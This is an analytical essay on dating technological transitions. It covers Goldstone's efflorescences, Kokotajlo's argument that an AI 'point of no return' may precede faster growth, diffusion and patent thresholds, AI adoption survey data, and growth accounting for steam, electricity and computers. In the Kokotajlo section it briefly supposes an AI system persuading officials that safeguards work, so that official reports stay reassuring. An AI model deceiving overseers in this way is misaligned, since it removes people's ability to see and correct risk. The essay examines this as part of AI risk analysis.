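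A natural test for a phase transition is whether a pattern that has held for centuries still holds, but old patterns have sometimes broken only temporarily. Mokyr (2017) describes growth as slow and intermittent for about 97% of recorded history. Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, argues that economic historians have paid too little attention to the surges in growth. Medieval Europe, Golden Age Holland and Qing China all had such surges, which Goldstone calls efflorescences. Population and living standards rose for a sustained period while cities grew and technology improved, but none of the surges led to a modern industrial society.

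An operational threshold must not count an efflorescence as a transition. Holland's golden age lasted for much of the seventeenth century, so a rule that required thirty years of rising population and living standards would probably have mistakenly counted it as a transition. Requiring 150 years would have excluded Holland, but if the industrial revolution began in 1760, it could not have been confirmed until 1910. Mokyr's wording is stricter still, since he writes that the system's dynamics were "unalterably changed", which no waiting period, however long, can establish.

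Goldstone looks at the sources of growth as well as its length, and finds Western growth after 1800 distinctive because it drew on fossil-fuel engines, science applied to production, and craftsmen and entrepreneurs who understood mechanics and experiment. In *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?*, Goldstone (2015) adds that an account of Britain between 1700 and 1900 must explain a sustained acceleration of income per head, rather than a one-time jump in productivity, through innovation in many areas, from energy and materials to transport and government.

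Counting the fields in which important inventions are appearing might allow an earlier verdict. Goldstone lists about ten innovations in Britain between 1700 and 1740, including the seed drill, the smelting of iron with coke, Newcomen's steam engine, the flying shuttle and crucible steel. Someone making this count in 1740 might have noticed something unusual, a generation before the usual starting date of the industrial revolution. But Goldstone compiled the list knowing which country industrialised, and criticises other scholars in the same essay for reasoning backwards from a known outcome to some earlier difference. Before using the count as a criterion, someone would need to compare it with counts for the best forty years of Holland and Qing China.

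Whether a change counts as irreversible also depends on which part of it has to last. Computing passes if the test is dependence on the technology, since people would find it about as hard to give up computers as electricity. But American productivity growth slowed again after 2005, so by that measure computing looks more like an efflorescence, a burst of growth that fades.

### Kokotajlo's argument

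*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that the important date is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, thinks growth is the wrong thing to wait for because this point might come years before or after world output accelerates.

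The argument starts from the observation that faster growth would be an effect of what AI can do, and would follow only after a delay while firms designed products, tested them and built factories. A point of no return would also be an effect of what AI can do, with its own delay. Suppose that the abilities needed for faster growth appear in year *a* and take *m* years to have their effect, while the abilities needed for a point of no return appear in year *b* and take *n* years. Then

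growth accelerates in year *a* + *m*

the point of no return comes in year *b* + *n*

Anyone who expects the point of no return to coincide with the acceleration of growth has to explain why dangerous AI and economically useful AI should arrive together and take similar amounts of time to have their effects. Kokotajlo sees no strong reason to expect either. If useful AI arrived in 2032 and took eight years to raise growth, while dangerous AI arrived in 2034 and took one year to have its effect, the point of no return would come in 2035, five years before growth accelerated, even though useful AI was invented first.

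Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the dangerous effects might come sooner. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to do many jobs more cheaply than people can, but a single system that cost a million dollars a day could still be worth running as the power behind a political faction. An AI system working against human interests might not need to seize power, only to persuade the authorities that existing safeguards were working and that the people asking for more were paranoid. Even without AI that has aims of its own, persuasion tools could damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on how to govern AI, or rival states could keep their best systems secret and off the market, so that growth did not rise.

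The historical case is European conquest. In the estimates Kokotajlo uses, world output in 1700 was still roughly on the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth clearly sped up only around 1850. Yet by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. Kokotajlo concludes that other peoples had already passed a point of no return, because they could do little to prevent Western dominance. Conquest could also be quick, as in Mexico, which Cortés took in two years.

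This case supports the possibility of a long gap, but it is weaker than it looks. An acceleration in the countries that matter may not show up in world output. The population of what is now the United Kingdom grew by an estimated 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39% from 1500 to 1700, so British figures might have given some warning. Historians also disagree about how secure Europe's position was. Goldstone defends the view that Britain and the West had no general economic advantage evident as late as 1700. Kokotajlo could still be right, because naval power is not the same as economic advantage. But if scholars cannot agree on Europe's lead three centuries later, it is doubtful that anyone could have identified a point of no return at the time. Kokotajlo also warns against relying heavily on the analogy.

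### Objections and replies

Matthew Barnett strengthened the essay's case in a comment pointing to the early slowdown that some economists expect from new general-purpose technologies. Bekar and colleagues doubt that it must happen, but Kokotajlo's argument needs only a delay. Another commenter objected to the claim that nobody can currently accelerate world growth, arguing that governments are already trying to make their countries richer. Kokotajlo replied that by "accelerate" he meant a noticeably higher rate, such as 9% a year or more.

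Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, remained unconvinced. According to Kokotajlo's later review of the essay, Christiano expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return because AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier ones. Companies could then deploy a system widely, and raise output, in the months or years before a much better system existed. In the notation above, *m* would be small. Christiano also objected to the historical precedent, and Kokotajlo said this objection deserved to be taken seriously. Kokotajlo still stood by the essay and wrote that the point of no return would probably come first.

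In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the version of the essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo considers whether growth should accelerate before a point of no return simply because AI has many more ways to be useful than to cause one. He replies that a real acceleration might require AI to automate something like 30% of the tasks people do (an illustrative figure), and that by then it could probably do enough to cause at least one point of no return. This reply depends on which tasks AI takes over first. If companies automated office work while governments kept AI out of weapons and politics, growth could accelerate well before the point of no return.

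### Whether anyone could observe it

In Arthur's model, the point of no return comes exactly when A's lead reaches 11 users. Many people may still be using B then, so the market may not look settled. An observer who knew how strongly people preferred each technology could identify that point when it came, but one who saw only their choices would have to wait until people had chosen A too many times in a row for it to be chance.

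The point of no return for AI is unlikely to be so exact. Kokotajlo thinks people would probably lose influence gradually over an extended period, not on a single day. The date would also depend on who was trying to change the outcome and what they could do. A canoeist drifting towards a waterfall passes the point of no return sooner with a paddle than with an outboard motor. Similarly, if governments gained the ability to halt AI development, the point of no return would come later even if the AI systems stayed the same. Lawfare describes *AI 2040: Plan A*, a more recent proposal by Kokotajlo and co-authors, as a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence. If such a policy worked, it would change the date that forecasters were trying to predict.

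Even a correct announcement that the point of no return had passed would have limited use, because by definition little could then be done about AI risk. A mistaken announcement could do harm, because people might stop trying to reduce the risk while they still could. Some of the routes that Kokotajlo describes would also be hard to notice. For example, if an AI system had persuaded officials that its safeguards worked, official reports would be reassuring.

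Kokotajlo accepts that world output is easier to measure, but prefers an imprecise definition of the right thing to a precise definition of the wrong one. He agrees with a suggested compromise, that the stock-market value of leading AI projects would be a significantly better guide than world output. Share prices respond quickly, but they reflect investors' expectations, so a bubble could raise a false alarm.

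The essay also proposes describing the period before the point of no return by several features: whether smaller AI failures occur that people can learn from, how widely people worry about AI risk, how many projects share the lead, how varied their systems are, and how strange and fast-moving the world has become. Observers could count the failures and leading projects, and survey people about their worry, while there was still time to act. Kokotajlo sets no thresholds for these features and acknowledges that the definition of the point of no return has no precise criteria for deciding whether it has been met.

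## Adoption and patent data as a way of dating arrival

Statisticians have long counted motors and computers, and they now count firms that use AI, though they can't count how much influence people still have over AI. Jovanovic and Rousseau used adoption counts to date the arrival of general-purpose technologies. Under their rule, an era starts when a technology reaches 1% diffusion in the median sector and ends when the diffusion curve flattens.

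### The one-percent rule

To date electricity, Jovanovic and Rousseau measured the share of a manufacturing industry's horsepower that came from electric motors. They had figures for 15 American industries at roughly ten-year intervals, and they dated the start of the era to when the median industry reached 1%. Using the median kept a few early adopters from setting the date. They drew a straight line between the medians for 1890 and 1900, which reached 1% in about 1894. Adoption levelled off in about 1929, so they put the end of the era at 1930.

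Jovanovic and Rousseau measured information technology by the share of computer equipment and software in an industry's capital stock (the value of all its equipment, buildings and software), since horsepower can't be used to measure computers. In their yearly data for 62 industries, the median share reached 1% in 1971. It was still rising when the data ended in the early 2000s, so they gave no end date.

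They present the 1% figure as a convention, leaving open whether it is the "right" percentage, and use it for both technologies so that both dates rest on the same standard. A different threshold would change the dates considerably. *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (Petralia 2017) cites Paul David's estimate that electricity supplied more than half of the power for driving machinery in the United States by 1920. A 50% rule would therefore have dated electrification about 25 years later. It would have missed information technology, because computers and software still made up less than a tenth of the American capital stock around 2000.

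A low threshold catches both technologies but makes false alarms more likely. Internal combustion engines also gained a share of factory horsepower, probably more than 1%, but then levelled off without replacing steam or electricity as the main source of power. Someone applying the rule to factories alone would have wrongly concluded that these engines were transforming factory power, when the transformation they brought was in road transport.

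The economists Cummins and Violante proposed a different rule, based on the technology's share of new capital, that also requires widespread adoption across industries. A technology's share of new capital rises sooner than its share of the existing stock. Suppose firms replace a tenth of their capital each year and start spending 5% of that money on a new technology. Its share of new capital is immediately 5%, but its share of the whole stock rises by only half a percentage point a year, so it takes two years to reach 1%.

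### When America electrified

The one-percent rule gives one of several reasonable dates for American electrification.

| Date | What happened | What the date measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1879 | Edison invented his light bulb | Invention of one important use |
| 1882 | A large central power station opened in New York | The start of commercial supply on a large scale |
| 1894 | Electricity reached 1% of horsepower in the median manufacturing industry | The start of adoption by factories in general |
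| About 1905 | Adoption stopped accelerating | The time when electricity was spreading fastest |
| By 1920 | Electricity supplied more than half of the power for driving machinery | Electricity's replacement of steam as the main source |
| About 1929 | Adoption levelled off | The end of the changeover in factories |

The dates span fifty years, and all of them are accurate. The advantage of the 1894 date is that anyone with the same horsepower figures would arrive at it. However, nobody could have announced it in 1894, because the calculation needs figures for the end of the decade. It is also a poor guide to economic effects, since productivity growth did not pick up until after 1915.

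Bekar and colleagues reject 1930 as an end date. They argue more generally that start and end dates are always clear in a theoretical model but "somewhat arbitrary" for real technologies, which decline in different ways. The three-masted sailing ship disappeared almost completely and the Victorian steam engine became limited to specialised uses, but neither has happened to electricity.

Jovanovic and Rousseau cite electricity's continued dominance as a reason to regard it as one of the breakthrough technologies of the modern era. This objection is a good one against treating 1930 as the end of electricity's importance, but they don't do that. The plateau of 1929 marks the end of the factories' move from steam to electric power, which is close to what an observer of a transition wants to know.

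### Patent tests

Adoption figures measure only how widely a technology has spread. Economists have used patents to study whether it also kept improving and made other inventions possible. Each patent cites the earlier patents it builds on, so patents in many fields should cite a patent on a general-purpose technology.

Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, measured this breadth with a generality score:

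*G* = 1 − (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

Each *s* is the share of a patent's citations that come from one technology class. The score is 0 if all the citations come from a single class, 0.5 if they are split equally between two, and 0.9 if they are split equally among ten.

Hall and Trajtenberg took the 780 most-cited patents from about three million granted in the US between 1967 and 1999. They then kept those that ranked in the top fifth on three measures: their own generality, the generality of the patents citing them, and the growth of their patent class over the next five years. Of the twenty that remained, eighteen concerned information and communications technology, especially software and internet commerce. The other two covered a process used in papermaking and sewage treatment, and absorbable surgical stitches.

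The result looks right, but it depends on how the measures are combined. When Hall and Trajtenberg ranked patents by generality alone, chemicals did best, partly because the US patent office splits chemistry into many closely related classes. Ranking by how long citations took to arrive favoured older, slower-moving fields such as packaging. They acknowledged that the measures contradicted one another and that there was no obvious way to combine them. They called the exercise a "qualified success", but judged it by whether it picked out the technologies they already expected to find.

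Moser and Nicholas (2004) applied a similar test to electricity and concluded that it did not meet the usual definitions of a general-purpose technology. They looked at how patents from 1976 to 2002 cited patents that publicly traded companies had obtained in the 1920s. The electrical patents from the 1920s had lower generality scores than those in other fields, received fewer citations each, and received them sooner.

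Bekar and colleagues reply that the test rests on a misreading of the theory, because no formal theory of general-purpose technologies predicts anything about patents. Citations record legal claims rather than technological dependence. The inventor of a washing machine needs electricity but has no reason to cite a patent on generating it, and people mention electricity less as it becomes more common. The managers who rearranged factories around electric motors left many of their changes unpatented. Moser and Nicholas also classed an improved electric contact as a chemical invention because its novelty was an alloy of silver and copper, although the contact was plainly part of an electrical system. They left out computers and communications too, for lack of data.

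These are strong reasons to distrust citations. Almost every activity in rich countries used electricity by the period in which Moser and Nicholas counted them, so if electricity looks narrow by that measure, the measure does not capture how widely a technology is used.

Petralia searched the text of patents instead of relying on citations, which can miss a technology's use. A 1960 tape recorder patent, for example, cited only communications and mechanical patents, but its description is full of electrical terms. Petralia looked for such terms in non-electrical patents and found them in fewer than 5% of technology classes in 1850 and in more than 80% by the end of the 1930s. Electrical patents also grew faster than any other large category, from about 1% of all patents in 1850 to almost 10% in 1930. To measure how well electricity combined with other technologies, Petralia counted how many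 outside classes appeared on the same patents as electrical ones. The count was low at first, but by the early 1920s it was higher than for any other category.

Petralia concluded that electricity had met all three criteria by then, nearly thirty years after it satisfied the one-percent rule. The method describes electricity better than citations do, but it is still a weak back-test because Petralia designed the measures to detect electricity and set no threshold for any of them. "Fastest-growing" and "most complementary" are rankings, so some technology always comes first, even when nothing important is happening.

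Whether AI passes as a general-purpose technology in patent data depends on which patents count as AI, so someone could get either answer by choosing the definition. *AI Technological Trajectories in Patent Data* compares four ways of identifying AI patents. Depending on the method, AI accounts for between 3% and 17% of all US patents, and all four methods agree on only 1.36% of patents. The narrowest set, identified by recent AI keywords, looks most like a general-purpose technology, with fast growth and high generality.

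### A test based on job advertisements

Patent data appear slowly because the US patent office takes about three years to examine an application and citations need roughly another decade to accumulate. In *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) looked for an earlier signal in the skills that employers ask for. They used about 200 million American online job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 to compare 21 technologies that had been fashionable at some time since 1995, including machine learning, blockchain, 3D printing and quantum computing.

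They ranked each technology on four measures. The first was how evenly its job advertisements were distributed across industries, which they used to judge how widely it had spread. The second and third were the number of research jobs and the share of its jobs that were in research, which they took as signs that it was still improving. The fourth was how evenly the research jobs were distributed across industries, since a technology that helps other industries innovate should appear in their research departments too.

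Machine learning ranked near the top on all four measures in 2019. It had the most research jobs, and these were more evenly spread across industries than those of any other technology. Related technologies, such as data science and big data, often appeared in the same job advertisements, so Goldfarb and colleagues think the whole group is more likely to be a general-purpose technology than machine learning alone. They found that blockchain, nanotechnology and 3D printing were unlikely to be general-purpose technologies in their current form.

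This test has two advantages over citations. The measures helped to predict patenting five years later, even after allowing for past patents, and they singled out machine learning three years before the public release of ChatGPT. They would not have done so in 2010, when few industries were advertising machine-learning jobs. However, an advertised job may go unfilled, and Goldfarb and colleagues say they observed no objective threshold in the ranking above which a technology counts as general-purpose. To find one, they would need job advertisements from the years when an accepted general-purpose technology was emerging. The nearest comparison they had was telecommunications, which was already mature in 2010.

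### Applying the one-percent rule to AI

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey provides the most frequent official figures on AI adoption. In September 2023 the Bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes at first and about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to cover AI use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. It was between 17% and 20% from December to early May, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By the two weeks ending on October 4, 2026, it had reached 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

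AI has almost certainly passed 1% in the median sector. If half of all sectors were still below 1%, and sectors were of similar size, the other half would have to average nearly 50%. The gaps between sectors are large, but probably not that large. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that, nationally, information, professional services, education and finance are well ahead, while farming, transport and construction lag. Kent Applied gives a figure of 27.6% for health care, which is not among the leading sectors.

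The rule gave a single year for electricity, but it gives a window of about eight years for AI, despite far more data. The national average was already 3.7% when the Bureau started asking in 2023, but many sectors could still have had almost no AI. The same is true of the 2.8% that Vannuccini and Prytkova cited for 2017. Measured by the share of firms using AI, the median sector could have reached 1% at almost any time between 2017 and 2025.

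### How the date moves with the unit

Jovanovic and Rousseau measured how much of an industry's power was electric, not how many firms used electricity, so a factory with one small motor contributed very little. A count of firms would give that factory the same weight as one that ran entirely on electricity, and would put the start of electrification before 1894.

Measures of AI adoption differ widely in what they count. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights firms by number of employees. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the Bureau's data by firm size. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts businesses that pay for AI, apparently using records from Ramp, a corporate card provider whose customers are not a random sample of American firms. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero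 and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about their firms and their own habits.

| What is counted | Result | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services | About 10% | Late 2025 | Tabarrok |
| US firms using AI in any business function | 24.6% | September–October 2026 | Kent Applied |
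| The same, only firms with 250 or more employees | 40.7% | October 2026 | Willison |
| The same, all firms weighted by employment | 32% (18% unweighted) | November 2025–January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Businesses paying for AI | More than 50% | September 2026 | FRED Blog |
| Firms in four countries using AI | 69% | Published February 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Executives' own use of AI | 1.5 hours a week on average | Published February 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |

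A threshold of half of all firms using AI would therefore be met according to two of these sources, but far from met according to the Census Bureau. The wording of the survey question matters as much as the sample. AI would have crossed a threshold of 15% of US firms in November 2025 because the Bureau changed its question.

Hours of work come closer to the idea behind the horsepower measure. An hour and a half is just under 4% of a 40-hour week, so executives as a group have passed 1% but would not meet a 10% threshold. Executives are not typical workers, and a median sector would need its own figure. If 20% of a sector's workers used AI for 4% of their time, AI would be involved in only 0.8% of the sector's hours. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) tracks the share of workers who use generative AI at work in five large sectors. Finance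 and professional services have the highest use, and manufacturing has had the fastest growth over the past year. These shares don't measure how much of the work AI does.

Jovanovic and Rousseau measured computers as a share of capital, which would probably give AI the latest date. Nobody can currently calculate that share by sector, because official figures combine AI with other software. Better statistics might not solve the problem, because most firms rent AI instead of owning it. A law firm that subscribes to an AI model adds nothing to its own capital stock, while the chips that run the model belong to a technology company. AI could do much of the work in the median sector and still make up less than 1% of that sector's capital. Factories also bought their current from power companies, but they owned the electric motors, so the horsepower figures included electricity.

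The other half of the rule, the flattening of the curve, has already given one doubtful signal. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of Census data titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". When Willison updated the chart a year later, use was rising steadily in firms of every size. The two series can't be joined exactly because the survey question changed, but the apparent decline clearly wasn't the end of adoption. By contrast, the plateau in electricity use had lasted for decades when Jovanovic and Rousseau identified it.

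Firms' plans may give a little advance notice of adoption. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms said at the start of 2025 that they planned to use AI within six months, and adoption at the end of June was in line with those plans.

### Adoption and organisational change

Many firms now use AI, but not much has changed. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Tabarrok reports that when the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment, 94.6% saw no change in the winter of 2023–24 and 95.7% saw none two years later. The share of firms using AI grew severalfold in between, partly because the survey's wording changed. These answers are a serious problem for any threshold that relies on the number of users to detect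 a transformation.

Economists who study earlier technologies would expect a delay while firms reorganise, and *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* reviews evidence that reorganising is slow and often fails. American hospitals that adopted electronic medical records with few health-technology workers nearby still had substantially higher costs six years later and had gained little. Hospitals with many such workers nearby saved money, but only after several years. The review assumes that AI is a general-purpose technology but leaves open whether it is a new one.

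In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan apply similar reasoning to AI's future. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to improve rapidly, but they think that people and organisations will change more slowly, and that the pace of this change will determine when the effects arrive. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. If they are right, a date based on capabilities or on the first wave of adoption could come long before one based on effects. Their view would be harder to defend if AI systems began to do much of the reorganising themselves, by redesigning a firm's processes as well as working within them.

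History offers some support for giving diffusion more weight than invention. *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021) compares the two as explanations of why some countries overtook others during three industrial revolutions. Japan came to dominate the production of key information technologies, but the United States was ahead in spreading them through its economy, and its lead in computer use widened in the 1990s. Japan's catch-up stalled in that decade, whereas someone who counted only inventions and output in the leading industries would have expected it to continue.

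The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect AI to start raising productivity at their firms. On average, they predict a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year.

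## Growth accounting for steam, electricity and computers

Even if firms make those gains, economists will have to work out whether AI caused them, since output per hour also rises when firms buy other equipment or hire better-educated workers. Growth accounting divides growth among such sources, and economists have extended it to isolate the contribution of a single technology. Their results for steam, electricity and computers show when each would have met a threshold based on productivity.

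### Separating one technology from the rest

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used a version of the method that the economists Oliner and Sichel had proposed for computers. In simplified notation,

*g* = *s*ₜ*k*ₜ + *s*ₒ*k*ₒ + *γa*ₜ + *φa*ₒ

Here *g* is growth in output per worker, and *k* is growth in capital per worker, with *k*ₜ for capital that embodies the technology (such as steam engines) and *k*ₒ for all other capital. The weight *s* on each type of capital is the share of national income that goes to its owners. TFP growth is *a*, with *a*ₜ for the industry that supplies the technology and *a*ₒ for the rest of the economy. The weights *γ* and *φ* are these two sectors' shares of output.

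The technology's own contribution to growth is *s*ₜ*k*ₜ + *γa*ₜ. Between 1974 and 1990, about 3.3% of US business income went to the owners of computers, software and telecommunications equipment. The amount of this capital per hour worked grew by roughly 12% a year, which contributed 0.41 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour. The industries that made it produced only 1.4% of output, but their TFP grew by about 19% a year, which contributed another 0.27 points. Together these contributions came to 0.68 points, half of all growth in output per hour. A technology can improve extremely fast and still add little to growth while its industry is young, because these two shares are small.

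### British steam power, 1760 to 1910

Crafts measured the stock of steam engines by their horsepower, using a count by the historian Kanefsky that is patchy for the early nineteenth century and after 1870. In 1800, steam supplied 35,000 horsepower in Britain and water supplied 120,000. Steam did not match water until 1830, six decades after James Watt patented an improved steam engine. In that year each supplied 160,000 horsepower, and steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital.

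Water power remained cheaper for many users because early steam engines burned so much coal. For the same work, a Newcomen engine needed about 30 pounds of coal, a Watt engine 12.5, a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century 5, and an engine of the early twentieth century 2.

To estimate TFP growth in steam power, Crafts looked at how fast its cost fell. If wages and other input prices stay the same, suppliers can only provide power more cheaply by using fewer inputs. A horsepower cost a Lancashire textile mill £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, both in the prices of 1900, which is a fall of 1.7% a year. The contribution to growth follows in three steps:

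saving per horsepower: £7.9 − £4.0 = £3.9

saving for the economy: £3.9 × 9.659 million horsepower = £37.67 million, or 1.84% of GDP

contribution to growth: 1.84% ÷ 40 years ≈ 0.05 percentage points a year

The growing number of engines contributed another 0.09 points, since steam capital per worker grew by 3.9% a year and earned 2.2% of national income. The cost calculation tends to overstate steam's contribution, because it assumes that users would have bought as much power in 1910 even at the 1870 price and uses one kind of mill in a district with cheap coal to represent the whole country.

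Crafts added railways, which depended entirely on steam, by reworking earlier studies of how much railways had saved. The table shows how many percentage points a year steam added to growth in British output per worker.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | None yet | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | None yet | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
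| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam's contribution to British growth peaked in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, about 80 years after Watt's engine. Trains contributed more to the peak than factories did, and if only stationary engines are counted, the peak comes after 1870. Crafts thinks steam's weak early contribution helps explain why British productivity grew so slowly during the industrial revolution, and concludes that steam was never important enough to be the main explanation of the country's growth in the nineteenth century.

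### Comparing steam with electricity and computers

Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, made a similar estimate for American electricity. It includes spillovers, which are productivity gains in other industries that the technology's suppliers aren't paid for, such as gains from redesigning a factory. All figures in this table are percentage points a year.

| Technology | Capital | TFP in supplying it | Spillovers | Total |
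|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain, 1850–70 | 0.18 | 0.20 | Not estimated | 0.38 |
| Electricity, US, 1899–1929 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Computers, US, 1974–90 | 0.41 | 0.27 | Not estimated | 0.68 |
| Computers, US, 1996–2001 | 1.02 | 0.77 | Not estimated | 1.79 |

The totals are less comparable than they look. Without spillovers, electricity's contribution drops to 0.30 points, less than steam's in its best twenty years. US statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which raises the measured contribution of computers, but nobody has done this for steam engines. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds a little under 0.1 points to the capital figure for computers and a similar amount to the TFP figure. Without it, computers still contribute about 0.5 points, more than steam.

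Steam would therefore never have met a threshold of 0.5 points a year. Electricity would have met it only if someone had measured the spillovers. Computers would have met it before 1990, at about the time economists were puzzled that they couldn't see computers' effect in productivity statistics. Crafts finds this less surprising than economists did, because computers affected productivity quickly by historical standards. He suggests that the real paradox is that people expected so much of them.

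A threshold could instead use the total contribution since the technology arrived. Summing the periods in the first table gives about 21 percentage points for steam over 150 years, and the same calculation gives roughly as much for computers in the United States between 1974 and 2001. Steam would have crossed a ten-point threshold in about 1863 and computers in about 1989. Steam looks minor in annual rates mostly because it spread so slowly.

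### The surge of the 1920s

Electricity has the most dramatic productivity record of the three, but only in one sector and one decade. David and Wright found that TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main manufacturing groups, so the acceleration probably had a common cause.

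David and Wright think it was partly electricity. Before the 1920s, many factories used "group drive", in which an electric motor turned a shaft that powered several machines. Owners had often added motors to buildings designed for steam, since it didn't pay to scrap a plant that still worked. Electricity from central power stations became much cheaper after about 1914, and the investment boom of the 1920s gave firms a reason to build new factories with a motor for each machine. These factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings because their walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, and managers could alter one department without stopping the rest.

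The labour market was changing at the same time. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the early 1920s hourly industrial wages were 50–70% higher relative to prices than they had been a decade before. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers stayed longer. Electricity therefore can't account for the whole surge. Britain's experience also suggests this. Once it had a national grid, Britain electrified its factories faster than the United States, but TFP growth in its manufacturing rose only from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% in 1924–37. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), a later version of the essay, David and Wright stress that a new technology's impact typically depends on this kind of coincidence in timing.

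A threshold based on national TFP would have had a much weaker signal. Over the decade, TFP rose by 76% in manufacturing but by only about 22%, or 2% a year, in the private economy as a whole.

### Why the gains come late

Some of the delay between a technology's arrival and its effect on productivity is real. Steam did little for British productivity in 1800 because water power was usually cheaper, so an economist who found no steam revolution in that year's figures would have been right. Electricity took about 40 years from the first commercial power stations to its largest effect on American growth, mainly because factories had to be rebuilt. A threshold based on productivity works well for such delays, because the transition has not yet reached the economy.

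Other delays arise from measurement. In a 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, the economist Chad Syverson explains the "productivity J-curve", which he developed with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock. Firms that retrain workers and redesign their processes around a new technology are investing, as they would be if they put up an office building. However, standard accounts record the cost of this work but not the asset it creates.

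Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units of output a year. One year, five of them redesign the firm around AI instead of making things. Statisticians see 95 units from 100 workers and record a 5% fall in productivity, although the five have created something valuable. The next year all 100 workers return to production and, thanks to the redesign, make 110 units. Measured productivity rises by almost 16%. This overstates the growth, partly because it includes the recovery from a fall that never happened, and partly because some of the extra output is a return on an investment that the statisticians didn't count.

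For earlier technologies, Syverson and colleagues found that productivity could be understated for well over a decade, with a cumulative error of more than 10%. A threshold based on measured productivity could therefore be met well over a decade late, and once the curve turned upward it could be met too easily. The J-curve also makes slow growth hard to interpret. Firms building a lot of invisible capital would show weak productivity, but so would firms getting nothing from AI. Telling them apart would require a separate measure of what firms spend on reorganising.

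Statistical agencies add a further delay. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) notes that about 13 years passed between Solow's 1987 remark about computers and a consensus that they had contributed significantly to growth. Economists needed more years of data, better price indexes and a change in 1999 that made software count as investment. A threshold calculated from the 1990 accounts would have treated most software as a running cost.

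David and Wright warn against using the history of electricity to predict when computers would raise productivity. The spread of computers by the late 1980s resembled that of electric power in American factories at the start of the twentieth century. They thought this meant it was too early to be disappointed, but not that a productivity surge had to follow.

### What growth would have been otherwise

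Growth accounting measures what a technology contributed, not how much slower growth would have been without it. If nobody had invented the railway, investors would have put at least some of their money into canals, ships or something else. The method implicitly assumes that they would not have invested it at all.

Economic historians have often used an alternative called social savings, which measures how much more it would have cost to do the same work with the older technology. It assumes that the money invested in the new technology would have earned as much elsewhere, so it counts the technology's contribution through TFP but not through capital. Using it lowers the estimated contribution to growth from 0.38 percentage points to 0.20 for steam in 1850–70, and from 0.68 to 0.27 for computers in 1974–90. Crafts expects many economists to favour an answer in between. The savings could be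 tiny in a technology's early years. One historian estimated that without Watt's engine, British national income in 1800 would have been about 0.1% lower.

Omitting spillovers has the opposite effect. They made up nearly half of the estimate for electricity, and no comparable figure exists for steam or computers. Crafts argues that steam's spillovers were negligible before 1850, because canals had already allowed large industrial towns to grow and because inventors had designed the main textile machines for other kinds of power. The spillovers may have been much larger later, when better engines encouraged bigger factories and steamships made trade cheaper. If so, steam's contribution was larger than the table shows and came even later.

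### AI's contribution so far

Nobody can yet use the equation to calculate AI's contribution to growth, because the US national accounts don't record AI separately. Researchers have tried several indirect methods, with estimates ranging from no detectable effect to about 0.6 percentage points of extra growth a year.

The highest figure comes from treating AI as a kind of software. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, used growth accounting to estimate how much producing and using software contributed to growth in US output per hour. That growth rose from 0.8% a year in 2012–17 to 2.0% in 2017–24, and software accounted for half of the increase. They take this as a sign that AI is already visible in the statistics. They also expect AI to affect growth sooner than steam did, because software production already makes up about 4% of GDP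 in some countries, a share that steam took about a century to reach.

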